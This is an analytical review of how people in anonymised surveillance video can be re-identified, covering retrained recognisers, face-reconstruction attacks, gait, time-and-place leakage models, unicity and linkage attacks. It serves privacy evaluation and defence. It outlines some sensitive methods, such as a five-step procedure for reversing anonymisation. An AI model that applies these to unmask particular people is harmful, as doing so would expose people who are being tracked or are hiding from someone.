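| Accuracy of the retrained recogniser among 1,000 people | Anonymisation methods |
|---|---|
| Above 60% | Blur; random grey pixels (DP Snow); Fawkes |
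| 30% to 60% | Black bar over the eyes; semi-transparent overlay (k-RTIO); coarse pixels with added noise (DP Pix); an artificial face (DeepPrivacy) |
| Below 30% | An artificial face with similar traits (CIAGAN); a sample of pixels with the gaps filled in (DP Samp); an average of ten faces (k-Same-Pixel) |

The same blurred photographs gave under 30% accuracy with one attacker and over 60% with another. A tester who had stopped at the ready-made recognisers would have reported less than half of the real leakage. The table does not rank products, however, because the researchers deliberately set the strength of each method so that accuracy started low. A heavier blur or a smaller bar would have given different results.

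Two methods did not fit the pattern. Against CIAGAN, the naive attacker did best. The researchers attribute this to CIAGAN swapping the face in every training photograph for another with similar traits, which leaves the recogniser little to learn from. Against k-Same-Pixel, the naive and retrained attackers did about equally poorly. Because the informed attacker is not always stronger, a careful tester will run both and report the higher rate.

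Against most anonymisation methods, recognisers trained on mixtures with 25%, 50% or 75% anonymised photographs worked about as well as those trained on anonymised photographs alone. Against the random grey pixels, the 75% mixture worked better, presumably because the recogniser needs some clean examples to learn what a face looks like.

Results also depend on which recogniser is used as the attacker. Eigenfaces, a technique from 1991, performed worst on clear photographs but beat most of the other recognisers on blurred and noisily pixelated ones. Choosing the attacker by its score on clear images, as most of the 49 papers in effect did, may therefore miss the strongest attacker on anonymised ones.

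### Fifty-seven walkers

The same researchers tested gait with recordings of 57 people who each walked 20 times while a motion-capture system tracked 52 points on the body. On the clear recordings, the recognisers identified between 80% and 98% of the walks, compared with a chance level of about 1.8%. The researchers then kept only the head or the legs, added random noise at three strengths, or kept only the change from one pose to the next, which erases the shape of the body.

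The naive attacker did no better than chance against any of these methods, so a test using only that attacker would have suggested perfect anonymity. When the attackers trained on the altered recordings, only the two heavier levels of noise kept the standard recogniser close to chance. The recognisers did best when they had only the legs or only the movement, so people can be identified by how they walk even when their build has been removed from the data. These recognition rates would not carry over to CCTV, because markers on the body give far cleaner data than a camera above a concourse.

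### Fewer people, and more distinct ones

Hanisch and colleagues then shrank the test group from 1,000 people to 500, 250 and so on down to three, with ten random draws at each size. Accuracy rose for every method, partly because guessing is easier with fewer people to choose from, but for most methods it rose by more than the chance level did. Accuracy on Fawkes images levelled off where accuracy on clear images had. With blur, the eye bar and the overlay, accuracy got near that level only in smaller groups.

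A small group of candidates is also realistic, because footage seldom comes without other information. A time stamp, a device number or a person's apparent age can reduce a thousand candidates to a handful before anyone looks at the face.

The ten draws gave quite different results, so it matters who is in the group. The researchers therefore tried choosing people deliberately. The two best strategies were choosing those a recogniser had already identified most accurately and choosing those whose templates lay far from everyone else's. For groups of between 15 and 500 people, both beat the best random draw by more than 10%. With the 57 walkers, no strategy beat the best random draw, perhaps because there were too few people to choose from.

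With three people in the gallery, careful selection raised accuracy against k-Same-Pixel from around 60% to around 90%. The 1/k proof, which would cap the rate at 10% for an average of ten faces, does not apply because the researchers had to adapt the algorithm to several photographs per person. They averaged each face with nine from a separate group of 200 people, none of whom was in the gallery. Those nine faces protect someone only if the attacker considers them candidates, and an attacker who knows that the person in the clip is one of three colleagues can rule them out.

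A re-identification rate measured on hand-picked people applies to the most recognisable members of a group, not to the average person in a crowd. Operators can still use it as a worst case.

### Attacks that rebuild the face first

Retraining a recogniser asks a tool for clear faces to cope with damaged ones. Todt and colleagues doubted that this was the best an attacker could do, and tried repairing the image first. Their attacker does not need to know which method the protector used, only to have a way of running photographs through it. The attack goes as follows:

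1. The attacker takes a large public collection of clear faces, none of which need belong to the targets.
2. The attacker runs them through the anonymisation software, and so obtains pairs of clear and anonymised images.
3. The attacker trains a neural network on the pairs to turn an anonymised image back into the clear one.
4. The attacker applies the network to the target's anonymised image.
5. The attacker searches an ordinary gallery of clear photographs with the repaired face, using an ordinary recogniser.

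Step 2 is fairly easy. The researchers give the example of a social media site that blurs bystanders' faces, where anybody can upload their own photographs and download the blurred versions.

The network can succeed by inversion or reconstruction. Inversion undoes the operation. If the software cuts a photograph into blocks and always shuffles them in the same order, the network can learn to restore the original exactly. Reconstruction uses regularities in faces to estimate what the software destroyed. For example, the structure of the face indicates where the eyes are, and the two eyes are usually the same colour. The estimate can be close enough for a recogniser to identify the person. Earlier attackers had used a general image-conversion network that works on small neighbourhoods of pixels, so it could not reassemble a shuffled picture. Todt and colleagues added a layer that connects every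 part of the image to every other part.

The network that repairs the faces was trained on images of 4,500 celebrities and tested on images of 300 others. Of 15 anonymisation methods, 11 were at least partly reversible, meaning that the attacker identified more people from the repaired images than from the anonymised ones. When the gallery contained clear photographs, the attacker identified the right person from a repaired face 49.2% of the time on average across all 15 methods and three recognisers, against a chance level of 0.3%. With an anonymised gallery the rate fell to 27.1%, which makes sense, because a repaired face resembles a clear photograph more than an anonymised one.

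The total of 11 slightly overstates the attack's success, because three of the 15 methods were reversible by design: the shuffled blocks, which the researchers included as an easy check on their attack, and two methods that let the holder of a secret key restore the picture. At least 8 of the other 12 were also partly reversible. Before the experiments, the researchers expected k-Same and the artificial faces to resist the attack, reasoning that both overwrite nearly everything that identifies a person.

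The research groups overlap, but they disagree mildly about method. Hanisch and colleagues consider retraining a recogniser the more straightforward way to find out whether any identifying information remains. Todt and colleagues consider reversal the worst failure an anonymisation method can have. For the person in the picture, reversal does seem worse, because a retrained recogniser only produces a name from a list, while a reconstructed face can be put into any face search engine or shown to a witness.

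### The attackers in the 2026 tests

Recent work has moved from anonymising faces to anonymising whole bodies. The newest programs replace the person in each frame with an artificial one in the same pose, so the video can still be used to train other software. Three papers from 2026 test their programs against three different attackers.

Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, assume an attacker who has original surveillance footage and tries to find the same people in an anonymised public release. They trained a body recogniser on clear images of 767 people and tested it on 700 others, with 1,400 clear probes and a gallery of 5,332 anonymised images. The top match was the right person for 16.9% of probes (the rank-1 rate), down from 62.4% without anonymisation, which they describe as a 73% reduction in risk. That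 is still about 120 times the rate expected by chance among 700 people, and the right person was among the top five matches for 31.0% of probes.

This is a naive attacker, since the recogniser never trained on anonymised bodies, and other results in the same paper suggest that this may matter a lot. An ordinary blur of the whole body brought the rank-1 rate down to 9.4%, lower than the paper's own program did. Yet the paper also reviews an earlier attack that retrieved the right identity from blurred faces 95.9% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because high-resolution portraits are much easier to identify than small pictures of pedestrians, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the 9.4%.

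In *ReGenHuman*, Sun, Barkataki and colleagues (2026) tested anonymised footage against a recogniser that specialises in matching people after they have changed their clothes. It relies on build, hair and movement, so it can follow someone from one day to the next. They anonymised 500 short sequences and used them to search an unanonymised gallery. The rank-1 rate was 86.6% when only the face was blurred, which shows that face blurring gives little protection when the rest of the body is visible. Coarsely pixelating the whole body barely helped, at 84.8%. Blacking out the body to leave only a moving silhouette still gave a rate of 17.4%, while their own program gave 1.4%.

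An artificial person protects better than a black shape, even though the black shape hides all appearance. Sun and colleagues suggest that the new appearance misleads the recogniser. That is probably right, but it is also a reason for caution. A recogniser that treats the false coat and hair as real will confidently pick somebody else, but an attacker who knows they are false can ignore them and concentrate on what the program copied from the original. In this program that includes the pose in every frame, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reusing it preserves gait. The design does ensure, as they guarantee, that no original pixel of the person reaches the output, but this guarantee does not cover gait.

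In *StablePrivacy*, Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) measured how well gait identifies people in anonymised footage. They applied a gait recogniser trained on other people's walks to a standard collection of pedestrian videos. It found the right person for 24.7% of the original videos and 13.0% of the anonymised ones. The figures were 22.4% and 12.8% for a second version trained on different data. Anonymisation roughly halved the leakage through gait.

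The paper acknowledges limits to its claim. Its attacker has clear photographs and the best available recognisers but does not adapt them to the anonymisation, and attackers who do are outside its scope. The paper also notes that there is no agreed rate below which a video counts as safe, so it reports reductions without setting a pass mark. The program lets some clothing type and colour through, which identifies anyone who is the only person in the group wearing that colour.

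One experiment in the paper comes close to an informed attack, although it is not presented as one. To show that anonymised video is still useful, the paper trains a person recogniser on it and tests the recogniser on clear video. The rank-1 rate is only about 3 points below that of a recogniser trained on the originals, so the recogniser trained on anonymised people is a capable one. Using it to search with anonymised probes would have been the informed attack that the paper leaves out.

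All three papers also tested DeepPrivacy2, an older program that replaces the whole body, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much the outcome depends on the attacker.

| Test | What the recogniser matches | Rank-1 rate before whole-body protection | With the authors' own program | With DeepPrivacy2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aufschläger and colleagues | General appearance | 62.4% | 16.9% | 8.6% |
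| Sun and colleagues | Bodies across changes of clothes | 86.6% (face blurred) | 1.4% | 29.0% |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Gait | 24.7% | 13.0% | 15.0% |

The galleries differ, so the percentages within a column are not strictly comparable. Still, DeepPrivacy2 looks like the safer choice in the first paper and one to avoid in the other two. FADM, another program that replaces bodies, fared worse. It roughly halved the rank-1 rate in the first test, to 33.4%, and had almost no effect in the second, where the rate was 86.4%.

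### Do worst-case tests overstate everyday risk?

Many people who publish footage would argue that hardly anyone will retrain a neural network to identify someone in it. Aufschläger and colleagues make a similar argument. They aim to stop large-scale automated matching, which they regard as the main route to mass surveillance, and do not claim to stop a determined observer who already knows something about the person.

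The re-identification tests are closed-set, meaning that the person in the clip is always in the gallery, so they overstate the chances of an attacker who cannot be sure of that. Suppose an attacker with a retrained recogniser names the right person 60% of the time among 1,000 candidates. If there is only a 1% probability that the person in the clip is among the 1,000, the top match is right 0.6% of the time. The test photographs are also better than station video. Todt and colleagues chose clear, high-quality faces because they reasoned that an anonymisation method that survives an attack on good images will also survive one on bad images. A pass is therefore some evidence that a method would work on station video, but a method that fails may still protect a face that is 20 pixels wide.

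The reply is less convincing about the effort an attack takes. An attacker needs a public collection of faces and a way to run the anonymisation software. Hanisch and colleagues think it realistic that the attacker will find out which software was used, and a blur is easy to spot anyway. Once one person has trained a recogniser, anyone else can use it.

A re-identification test measures how often attackers succeed, not how many people will try. Wagner and Boiten's advice to keep the components of risk separate applies here. An operator could reasonably decide that few people will try, and publish a clip despite a re-identification rate of 60%. It would be a mistake to justify the same decision by testing against a naive attacker and recording the risk as 10%, because the estimate of how many people will try would then be hidden in a figure meant to measure how often attacks succeed.

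The software tests may well underestimate the risk that acquaintances will recognise people in anonymised footage. Aufschläger and colleagues accept that acquaintances may still recognise people from their pose and build, which their program has to keep for the images to remain useful. A colleague who has watched the woman in the clip walk in every morning for years needs no gallery or training data to recognise her.

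## Identification by time, place and movement

The time and place of a clip can also identify the person in it, even if software has replaced her with an artificial person. For example, she may be the only commuter who travels at that hour. Re-identification tests do not detect this kind of leakage because they measure only how well a recogniser matches one image of a person with another.

### Leakage without a face

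Saini (2012), in *Privacy-Aware Surveillance System Design*, proposed a measure that accounts for the setting. The measure is called W3-Privacy in the 2014 journal version, after the "what, when and where" of an event, according to *Pradeep Atrey's Research on Privacy-aware Multimedia Surveillance for Public Safety*, a summary by one of the paper's authors.

The model starts with the face, which it calls "who" evidence. If a viewer can recognise the face, the identity leakage is 1. If not, the viewer still has "what" evidence (the activity, and also gait, clothes and company), and perhaps "when" and "where" evidence. Each piece narrows the group of people that the person on camera could belong to. The leakage is then

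leakage = ρ / G

where ρ is the number of people in the frame and G is the number of people who fit everything the viewer can tell.

The thesis gives the example of a building called Great Residences. Many people snack, and many people do things at 4 pm, but only John and Mike snack there at 4 pm. G is therefore 2, and a frame showing one person snacking there at that hour has a leakage of 1/2. Without the place or the time, the group would be far larger and the leakage close to zero.

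If both men are in the frame, ρ is 2 and the leakage is 1, although the viewer still cannot tell which is which. So the formula gives the probability that a particular member of the group is in the frame. The probability of naming a particular figure correctly is 1/G, which equals the leakage only when one person is in the frame.

Saini tested the model on video of two people walking in a university lab. Ten graduate students used the lab, and an average of five came in during the day. The two larger group sizes in the table are guesses in round numbers.

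| What the viewer can tell | Estimated group | Leakage with two people in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is walking | 100,000 | 0.00002 |
| The same, and whether it is day or night | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| The same, and which lab it is, but not the time | 10 | 0.2 |
| The activity, the lab and the time of day | 5 | 0.4 |

Place was the most revealing fact in Saini's tests. Three of Saini's colleagues watched degraded versions of the video and said whether they could recognise the faces, the time and the place. When Saini reduced the number of brightness levels until nobody could recognise a face, the colleagues could still read a sign that named the lab, so the leakage was 0.2. In a second video, which showed four people outside the same floor, a blur hid the faces, but the colleagues could still recognise the place and the daylight, and the leakage was 0.8. Automatic detectors had found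 no face, text or time in that version, which gave a leakage of zero.

The model scores a whole video by its worst frame, because a viewer who identifies someone in a single frame can follow that person through the rest.

### From leakage to privacy loss

Leakage does not measure whether the footage shows anything the person would want to hide, so Saini multiplies leakage by a sensitivity score. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among the things footage might reveal, such as companions, place or clothes. The score is the sum of the weights of the things the footage does reveal.

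In one experiment, a patient wants to hide which doctor he sees and which hospital he visits, and gives each a weight of 0.5. A picture that shows only his face has a leakage of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so the privacy loss is 0. The loss is 0.5 if the picture also shows his companion, and 1 if the hospital's name is added.

Scoring a clear face as zero is debatable. Saini argues that faces are public and that people seldom mind showing theirs. That is reasonable for a single picture, but in a camera network a viewer can match a clear face with other footage, including the footage from outside the hospital.

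Saini also notes that people can lose privacy by not appearing on camera. For example, John tells his friends that he is going to a hospital, which has cameras around its general clinic but none around its specialist clinic, to protect the patients there. A friend who sees the footage and does not find John in it can guess that he visited the specialist clinic. The thesis scores this loss as (1 − leakage) × sensitivity, which does not work well because a blurred crowd, with leakage near zero, would score almost the maximum for absence even though nobody can tell who is missing from it.

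### What a second camera adds

A viewer may know which ten people use site 1 and which eight use site 2, and that only two people use both. A faceless figure at site 1 could then be any of ten people, and one at site 2 any of eight. If the viewer can tell from height and clothes that the same person appears at both sites, only two candidates remain. The leakage rises from 1/8 to 1/2, although neither camera has recorded anything new. For several cameras, Saini drops ρ and gives each person a separate leakage of 1/G, where G is the number of people who belong to all the groups that fit.

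Identifying one person can also help identify others. In a half-hour lab video of three people, each event considered alone left four candidates for each person. Combining the events narrowed the first person to student 4 or 7 and the second to student 7. The first person therefore had to be student 4, which cut the third person's candidates from four to two.

Saini then filmed six actors at the entrance, an audio lab, the staff club and the canteen of a department where the viewer expected 40 people. The actors gave a weight of 0.45 to the people they were with, 0.30 to being seen running, 0.15 to height and 0.10 to clothes. The table shows three of the six actors.

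| Actor | Places | Candidates left | Leakage | Sensitivity | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Actor 4 is much easier to identify than actor 2 but loses slightly less privacy, because the cameras recorded actor 4 only walking alone. Different weights could easily reverse the order of privacy loss, so it is sensible to report the leakage separately.

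### k-anonymity

The term k-anonymity comes from database research. Gao, Sun and Cai (2019) explain in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces* that a dataset has k-anonymity if every person in it looks the same as at least k − 1 others. The k-Same method for averaging faces applies the same idea to photographs.

Latanya Sweeney, the computer scientist who proposed k-anonymity, had shown the need for it in 1997. Powar and Beresford (2023) recount in their review, *SoK: Managing risks of linkage attacks on data privacy*, how she found the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in a health insurance dataset without names. She matched the sex, date of birth and postcode in the records with a list of voters, and used Weld's well-publicised collapse during a speech to identify the right hospital stay.

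One way to measure how identifiable people are from movement data is to count how many share the same most-visited places. According to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, the top two are usually home and work. An outsider can often find out both. A study cited by Powar and Beresford found that grouping workers in the United States by the census tracts where they live and work puts 7.4% of them in a group of two or fewer. A camera at the end of a commuter's street and another outside her office would reveal much the same information.

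A large k does not guarantee privacy. If ten people fit the description of a figure on camera and all ten went into the same clinic, the viewer learns something about each of them without identifying anybody. Gao and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack. They use the term background knowledge attack for cases where the viewer knows, for example, that eight of the ten were abroad that day and so has only two candidates left. Later methods, some of which add noise to a database's answers, are meant to prevent these attacks.

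### Unicity

To calculate k-anonymity, a tester has to decide in advance which facts the attacker knows. Unicity avoids this by drawing the facts at random. The tester picks one person's trajectory from a dataset, draws a few points from it (each a place and a time), and counts how many trajectories in the dataset contain all of them. If only that person's trajectory does, the points single that person out. The unicity of the dataset is the share of people singled out in this way.

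The best-known result comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, which analysed fifteen months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people. Each record was accurate to the hour and to the area covered by one phone mast. Four random records per person were enough to single out 95% of the people.

Simple arithmetic shows how a few sightings can identify someone. Take 100,000 passengers and assume that sightings are independent and that each one, such as "north entrance, between 7.50 and 8.00 on Monday", fits one passenger in 20. One sighting leaves 5,000 candidates, two leave 250, three leave about 12, and four leave fewer than one on average. Real sightings are not independent. Most people who arrive at 7.52 on Monday also do so on Tuesday, so the second sighting narrows the group less than the first. An unusual trip, such as a visit to the dentist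 on a Wednesday afternoon, narrows it more.

*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that four location points, accurate to an hour and about a square kilometre, would single out 93% of people even among 60 million. Its lower bound is only 22%, but that is still above the 5% maximum re-identification risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

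A unicity of 95% means that someone who already knows four true facts about a person in the data could, in 95% of cases, find the rest of her trajectory. It does not mean that an attacker could name 95% of the people. The risk is still serious, because a jealous ex-husband may well know four places where she has been and want to know the others.

### Number-plate readers

A number-plate reader is a camera that records each passing vehicle's plate, the time, the place and the direction of travel. Gao and colleagues studied one month of these records from Guangzhou, China, covering 14 million vehicles and 260 million sightings. Five records were enough to single out about 90% of the vehicles, even when each time was accurate only to half a day. Replacing the plate numbers with random codes would not have prevented this, because a code that stays with a car for a month still links its sightings.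 The results are for vehicles, so an attacker would still have to work out who was driving a shared family car.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to remove the most revealing records. This increased the average number of drivers who match a set of three sightings by more than 20%, while removing less than 8% of the data. That is a good trade-off, although some drivers may remain unique even when the average rises.

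The other remedy makes the times less precise but leaves the places unchanged, because the readers do not move. The software widens the time interval at each reader until enough vehicles fall into it. Transport planners therefore get fairly exact times for a busy road at rush hour but may lose several hours of precision for a quiet one at night.

### Following pedestrians

Pedestrians carry no equivalent of a number plate, so software has to link sightings of them by face, clothes, build or gait. If each link is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four links in a trajectory of five sightings are right only about 66% of the time. Linking errors protect people somewhat, but they can also attach one person's movements to another.

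Better software, especially recognisers that can still match people after they change clothes, makes trajectories longer and people easier to single out, even if the operator never stores a name.

Publishing only totals, such as the number of people who pass each camera every hour, does not always hide individuals' movements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, reconstructed individual trajectories from aggregated mobile phone data. People move in regular ways, so an attacker can often find likely matches between the people counted in one hour and those counted in the next. Trajectories are probably harder to recover from camera counts, since a phone network follows people all day while a station camera records them for a few seconds.

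### Several cameras on the same person

The cameras in a station often film the same spot from different sides. *SoK: Multi-Perspective-Video-Anonymization* (Amar, Moured and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies of video anonymisation and marks only four methods as suitable for several cameras. It assumes an informed attacker who holds all the protected streams and can merge the views into one template. Someone other than the operator might hold all the streams. In 2021 hackers got into the live and archived feeds of more than 150,000 cameras run by the security company Verkada, in places that included hospitals and prisons.

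Each extra view is another chance for the protection to fail. If a face detector finds 95% of faces and its mistakes on different cameras are independent, a person seen by four cameras will have a clear face in at least one view about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Under Saini's worst-frame rule, that one view exposes the person in all four.

Anonymised views from different cameras also have to agree with one another. If an anonymiser gives a woman a red coat on one camera and a green one on the next, an attacker knows to ignore the coat. DisguisOR, a method for operating theatres, avoids this by building a 3D model of each person from cameras that record depth as well as colour, giving the model a generic face, and drawing it into every view. The method needs too much computation to run in real time, and the review lists tests of how useful its output is but none of how well it protects privacy.

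However, agreement between views also creates a problem, because an artificial woman who looks the same on every camera works like a pseudonym. An attacker who cannot see who she is can still follow her from the entrance to the platform, and a handful of sightings may single her out. Amar and colleagues count consistency across cameras as a form of utility, partly because shops want to follow customers around a supermarket. Sun and colleagues similarly expect a good video anonymiser to keep the artificial person the same between frames. An operator could reasonably keep the same artificial person on all the cameras that film one spot, and switch to another when she moves on. That would cut her trajectory into short pieces but make the video useless for studying routes.

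Even if a program replaces a person's body in a video perfectly, the surroundings can still help identify them. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) presents MOSAIC, which replaces the whole body while keeping the scene and the action, and tests it partly on clips from the Belvedere Museum in Vienna. In Saini's terms, MOSAIC removes the "who" and keeps the "where" and much of the "what". This probably matters little among the visitors to a large museum, but it could matter a great deal on a hospital ward with six patients.

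### Linking footage with other data

A linkage attack combines a dataset with information from elsewhere to learn something about a person in it, as Sweeney did with the voter list. Powar and Beresford analysed 94 attacks on published datasets and argue that all of them are linkage attacks of some kind. Recognising an acquaintance in the street fits their definition too, since it links a face to a private memory of faces and names.

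Cameras can supply either the movement records or the information that links them to a named person. Researchers and journalists have had access to New York taxi records, which give the time and place of each trip but not the passengers' names. Paparazzi photographs of celebrities getting into taxis often show the cab's number, and *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how combining the photographs with the records makes it possible to track the celebrities' journeys. Gao, Lu and Cai (2020), in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability under linkage attack across multi-source individual mobility data*, examine a similar combination of number-plate records and parking payments.

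Powar and Beresford describe the result of an attack by the estimated size of the group that fits all the facts, which is Saini's G, and the attacker's confidence, between 0 and 1, that all the facts concern the same person. For example, an attacker might have narrowed a figure's identity down to one employee but be only 60% sure that the sightings on two cameras show the same person. The leakage would be 1 in Saini's model, because the model doesn't include the attacker's confidence.

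Weld's case started a long argument about how widely such attacks would work. Daniel Barth-Jones, a critic of this research, pointed out in 2012 that the insurance data and the voter list each covered only part of the population, so a unique match might still be the wrong person. Weld was different because his hospital stay and his vote were both public knowledge. Barth-Jones also called the threat described in de Montjoye's work unrealistic because the research did not re-identify people en masse or show that an attacker would have the outside data.

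Powar and Beresford reply that an attack on one chosen person is a real threat even if nobody can repeat it on everyone. They cite a Catholic official who resigned after someone matched location data from the dating app Grindr with his home and workplace. Barth-Jones is right that unicity does not measure the risk to an average person from an attacker who knows nothing about her. But the people whom cameras endanger most, such as someone hiding from a former partner, usually face an attacker who knows a lot about them.

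### What the attacker is assumed to know

All these measures depend on assumptions about outside knowledge, and Saini's depends on them most. In the thesis, Saini acknowledges that group sizes are hard to measure accurately and suggests estimating them from local knowledge, such as fewer than ten people for a private office and thousands for an underground station. If eight students rather than five used the lab during the day, the leakage in the first video would be 0.25 instead of 0.4.

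The single-camera formula also averages group sizes over times and places. If 18 people use a building by day and 2 by night, the average is 10, so the formula gives a leakage of 0.1 for one person on camera at 3 am, when the true figure is 0.5. An operator can avoid this by calculating leakage separately for each time slot.

Attackers may know more than the model assumes. In the department experiment, two candidates remained for actor 1. If the viewer also knew that one of them was on holiday, the leakage would rise from 0.5 to 1 without any change in the video. Attackers may also be wrong about who is on camera, because the rules assume that everybody in the video is one of the 40 expected people, just as a closed-set search assumes that the person is in the gallery. A visitor who took the same route as actor 1 would be mistaken for one of two members of the department, and the calculated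 leakage would still be 0.5.

Real attacks seem to do worse than unicity suggests. In *Privacy Vulnerability of Published Anonymous Mobility Traces*, Ma, Yau and colleagues considered an attacker who sees people in public places or learns what they inadvertently reveal. According to Gao and colleagues, ten such pieces of information would let the attacker identify the traces of 30% to 50% of the victims. One likely reason is that unicity draws its points from the dataset itself, so they always match exactly, whereas a witness may remember the wrong entrance or be wrong about the time by a quarter of an hour. Wang, Li and colleagues similarly object in *Anonymization and De-Anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* that earlier work either calculated theoretical limits or simulated attacks on artificial datasets, so it was unclear how well the theory would hold in practice.

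No tester can list everything an attacker might know. Powar and Beresford consider it intractable to anticipate every dataset that someone could link, now or later, and they would treat privacy as a risk to manage rather than a property to prove. The British regulators' "motivated intruder" test takes a similar approach. A practical version for a station camera would be to calculate and publish a separate group size for each kind of attacker.

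Saini proposes reducing what the viewer knows. Local security guards recognise the building, the hour and the regulars, so hiding faces from them achieves little. Saini would instead send the video to operators at a remote site, after removing signs of where and when it was recorded, and reassign the cameras at random so that nobody watches one place long enough to learn the routines there. This protects people only from the operators. Once someone publishes the video, its viewers will include people who know the building.

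## Leakage scores for attributes, faces and stored templates

A full re-identification attack requires a gallery, a recogniser and often a round of retraining, so developers comparing many protections usually calculate quicker scores instead. They might check which personal traits a classifier can still detect in the protected picture, or measure how far the face template has moved from the original. Similar scores exist for stored templates and for the people whose images trained the system. All of these scores are substitutes for running an attack, and a good score does not always mean that the attack would fail.

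### Traits that a classifier can still find

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2025), in *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection*, used one to compare eleven ways of protecting whole bodies. They labelled about 10,000 photographs with 18 traits, including a visible face, skin colour, sex, disability and several kinds of clothing. The score takes four steps:

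1. The tester trains the classifier on unprotected photographs to estimate how likely it is that each trait shows in a picture.
2. The tester protects a separate set of photographs and runs the classifier on them.
3. For each trait, the tester ranks the protected photographs by the classifier's confidence and calculates the average precision, just as for a ranked gallery.
4. The mean over all the traits is the class-averaged precision. A lower figure means better protection.

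The eleven protections scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Three that alter the whole picture did best, at 0.50 to 0.55. Blurring, encrypting or masking only the person came next, at 0.55 to 0.59. Replacing people with artificial ones scored 0.64, about the same as leaving the photographs unaltered.

These figures are hard to interpret without the chance level. A classifier that ranked the photographs at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of photographs with the trait, or about 0.90 if 90% of them show a face. The table shows the percentage drop in average precision for five of the traits.

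| Protection | Face | Sex | Nudity | Disability | Medical scrubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred body | 5.7% | 1.1% | 52.9% | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Solid mask over the body | 5.5% | 1.1% | 59.4% | 9.8% | 24.9% |
| Low resolution, then sharpened by software | 3.0% | 0.8% | 45.1% | 57.2% | 30.5% |
| TeD-SPAD, which alters the whole picture | 2.8% | 0.8% | 44.0% | 53.8% | 72.9% |
| Artificial person | 0.5% | 0.4% | 51.3% | −0.2% | 13.5% |

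A solid mask removes the face completely, yet the score for faces fell by only 5.5%. This is probably because most of the photographs show a face, which left the score little room to fall. Abdulaziz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels, such as skin colour and casual clothing, apply to most of the collection. A more informative measure would be how much of the gap between the score on clear photographs and chance remains after protection. If guessing scores 0.90 and the classifier scores 0.98 on clear photographs and 0.93 on protected ones, the score has fallen by about 5%, but the classifier has lost 0.05 of its 0.08 advantage over chance.

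The labels also record only whether a trait is visible, so the classifier is right to find a face, a skin colour and an apparent age on an artificial person, even though they are not the original person's. This is why artificial people rank near the bottom. Low resolution ranks near the top, although Abdulaziz and colleagues admit that people can still make out clothing, skin and hair colour. They suggest reading the score together with a second one, which counts the people who still look similar after protection.

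The figures for medical scrubs show a different kind of leakage, because the classifier can predict scrubs from a hospital bed in the background even when the person is masked. Saini's colleagues also relied on the background when they read the sign on the laboratory wall.

The attacker in this test is naive, because the classifier learned only from clear photographs. Abdulaziz and colleagues did train an object detector on the protected photographs, to test how useful they were. The detector therefore had an advantage that the attack lacked, and a classifier trained on protected photographs would probably find more.

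To test whether an attacker can infer a trait, the tester needs faces labelled with its value. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *FDeID-Toolbox*, ran ready-made classifiers on clear and protected faces from a collection with seven ethnic groups and a balance of men and women. On clear faces, the classifiers identified sex correctly 94.4% of the time and ethnic group 72.0% of the time. After the stronger of two blurs, the figures were 93.6% and 69.3%. With a black mask over the face, they were 65.4% and 20.3%, still above the chance levels of about 50% and 14%.

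The toolbox paper lists these results under utility, so a higher figure counts in a method's favour. That might suit a shop that wants to know who its customers are, but a commuter who doesn't want a camera to record her ethnicity would regard the same 69.3% as leakage.

### Asking a vision-language model what it can see

A tester can ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to look for any trait, whereas a classifier detects only those on a fixed list. *Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) uses a vision-language model at several points in a program that edits the privacy-sensitive parts of photographs.

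The model first checks each photograph for private content. In a labelled test, it flagged 97.5% of the private photographs when any kind of private content counted, 85% when the criterion was faces and 78% when it was personal opinions. After the program edits a photograph, the model compares the original and edited versions side by side and scores from 0 to 100 how well the editing resolved the privacy problems. It also transcribes any remaining text, which a separate calculation compares with the text in the original.

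The table shows results for photographs of indoor scenes. Text similarity and face similarity are 1 for an unchanged picture.

| Version | Model's mark out of 100 | Face similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| FaceAnonSimple, which replaces faces | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Unsafe2Safe, with edit instructions | 21.4 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

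DeepPrivacy2 replaced the people and reduced face similarity by about two-thirds, but the model gave the result the same score as an unchanged picture. Posters and name badges, which DeepPrivacy2 does not alter, may have lowered the score. Or the model may have treated the realistic generated face as a real person's. A single score cannot distinguish between these explanations, which would call for different remedies.

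The score is the model's judgment and has no natural zero. On another collection, the model gave unchanged photographs an average of 7.7, so DeepPrivacy2's 11.1 was an improvement of only about 3 points. On a third collection, of everyday scenes, Dinh and Jin calculated privacy scores only for photographs that the model had flagged as private, so anything it missed at that stage could not lower the program's scores.

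Another of their scores uses the model to guess the race of the people in each picture and then measures how evenly the guesses are spread, from 0 if everyone falls into one group to 1 if all the groups are equally common. Dinh and Jin treat a higher score as better privacy. That seems wrong as a measure of what an attacker learns about one person, because an unprotected video of a perfectly mixed crowd would score 1 while showing everyone's race.

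The text score is more convincing because a tester can check it against the original. The same approach would suit surveillance footage. A tester could ask the model what the woman's badge says or which platform she is on, and report the share of correct answers for clear video and for protected video. This would also measure leakage through place and time, which face scores miss.

### How far the face has moved

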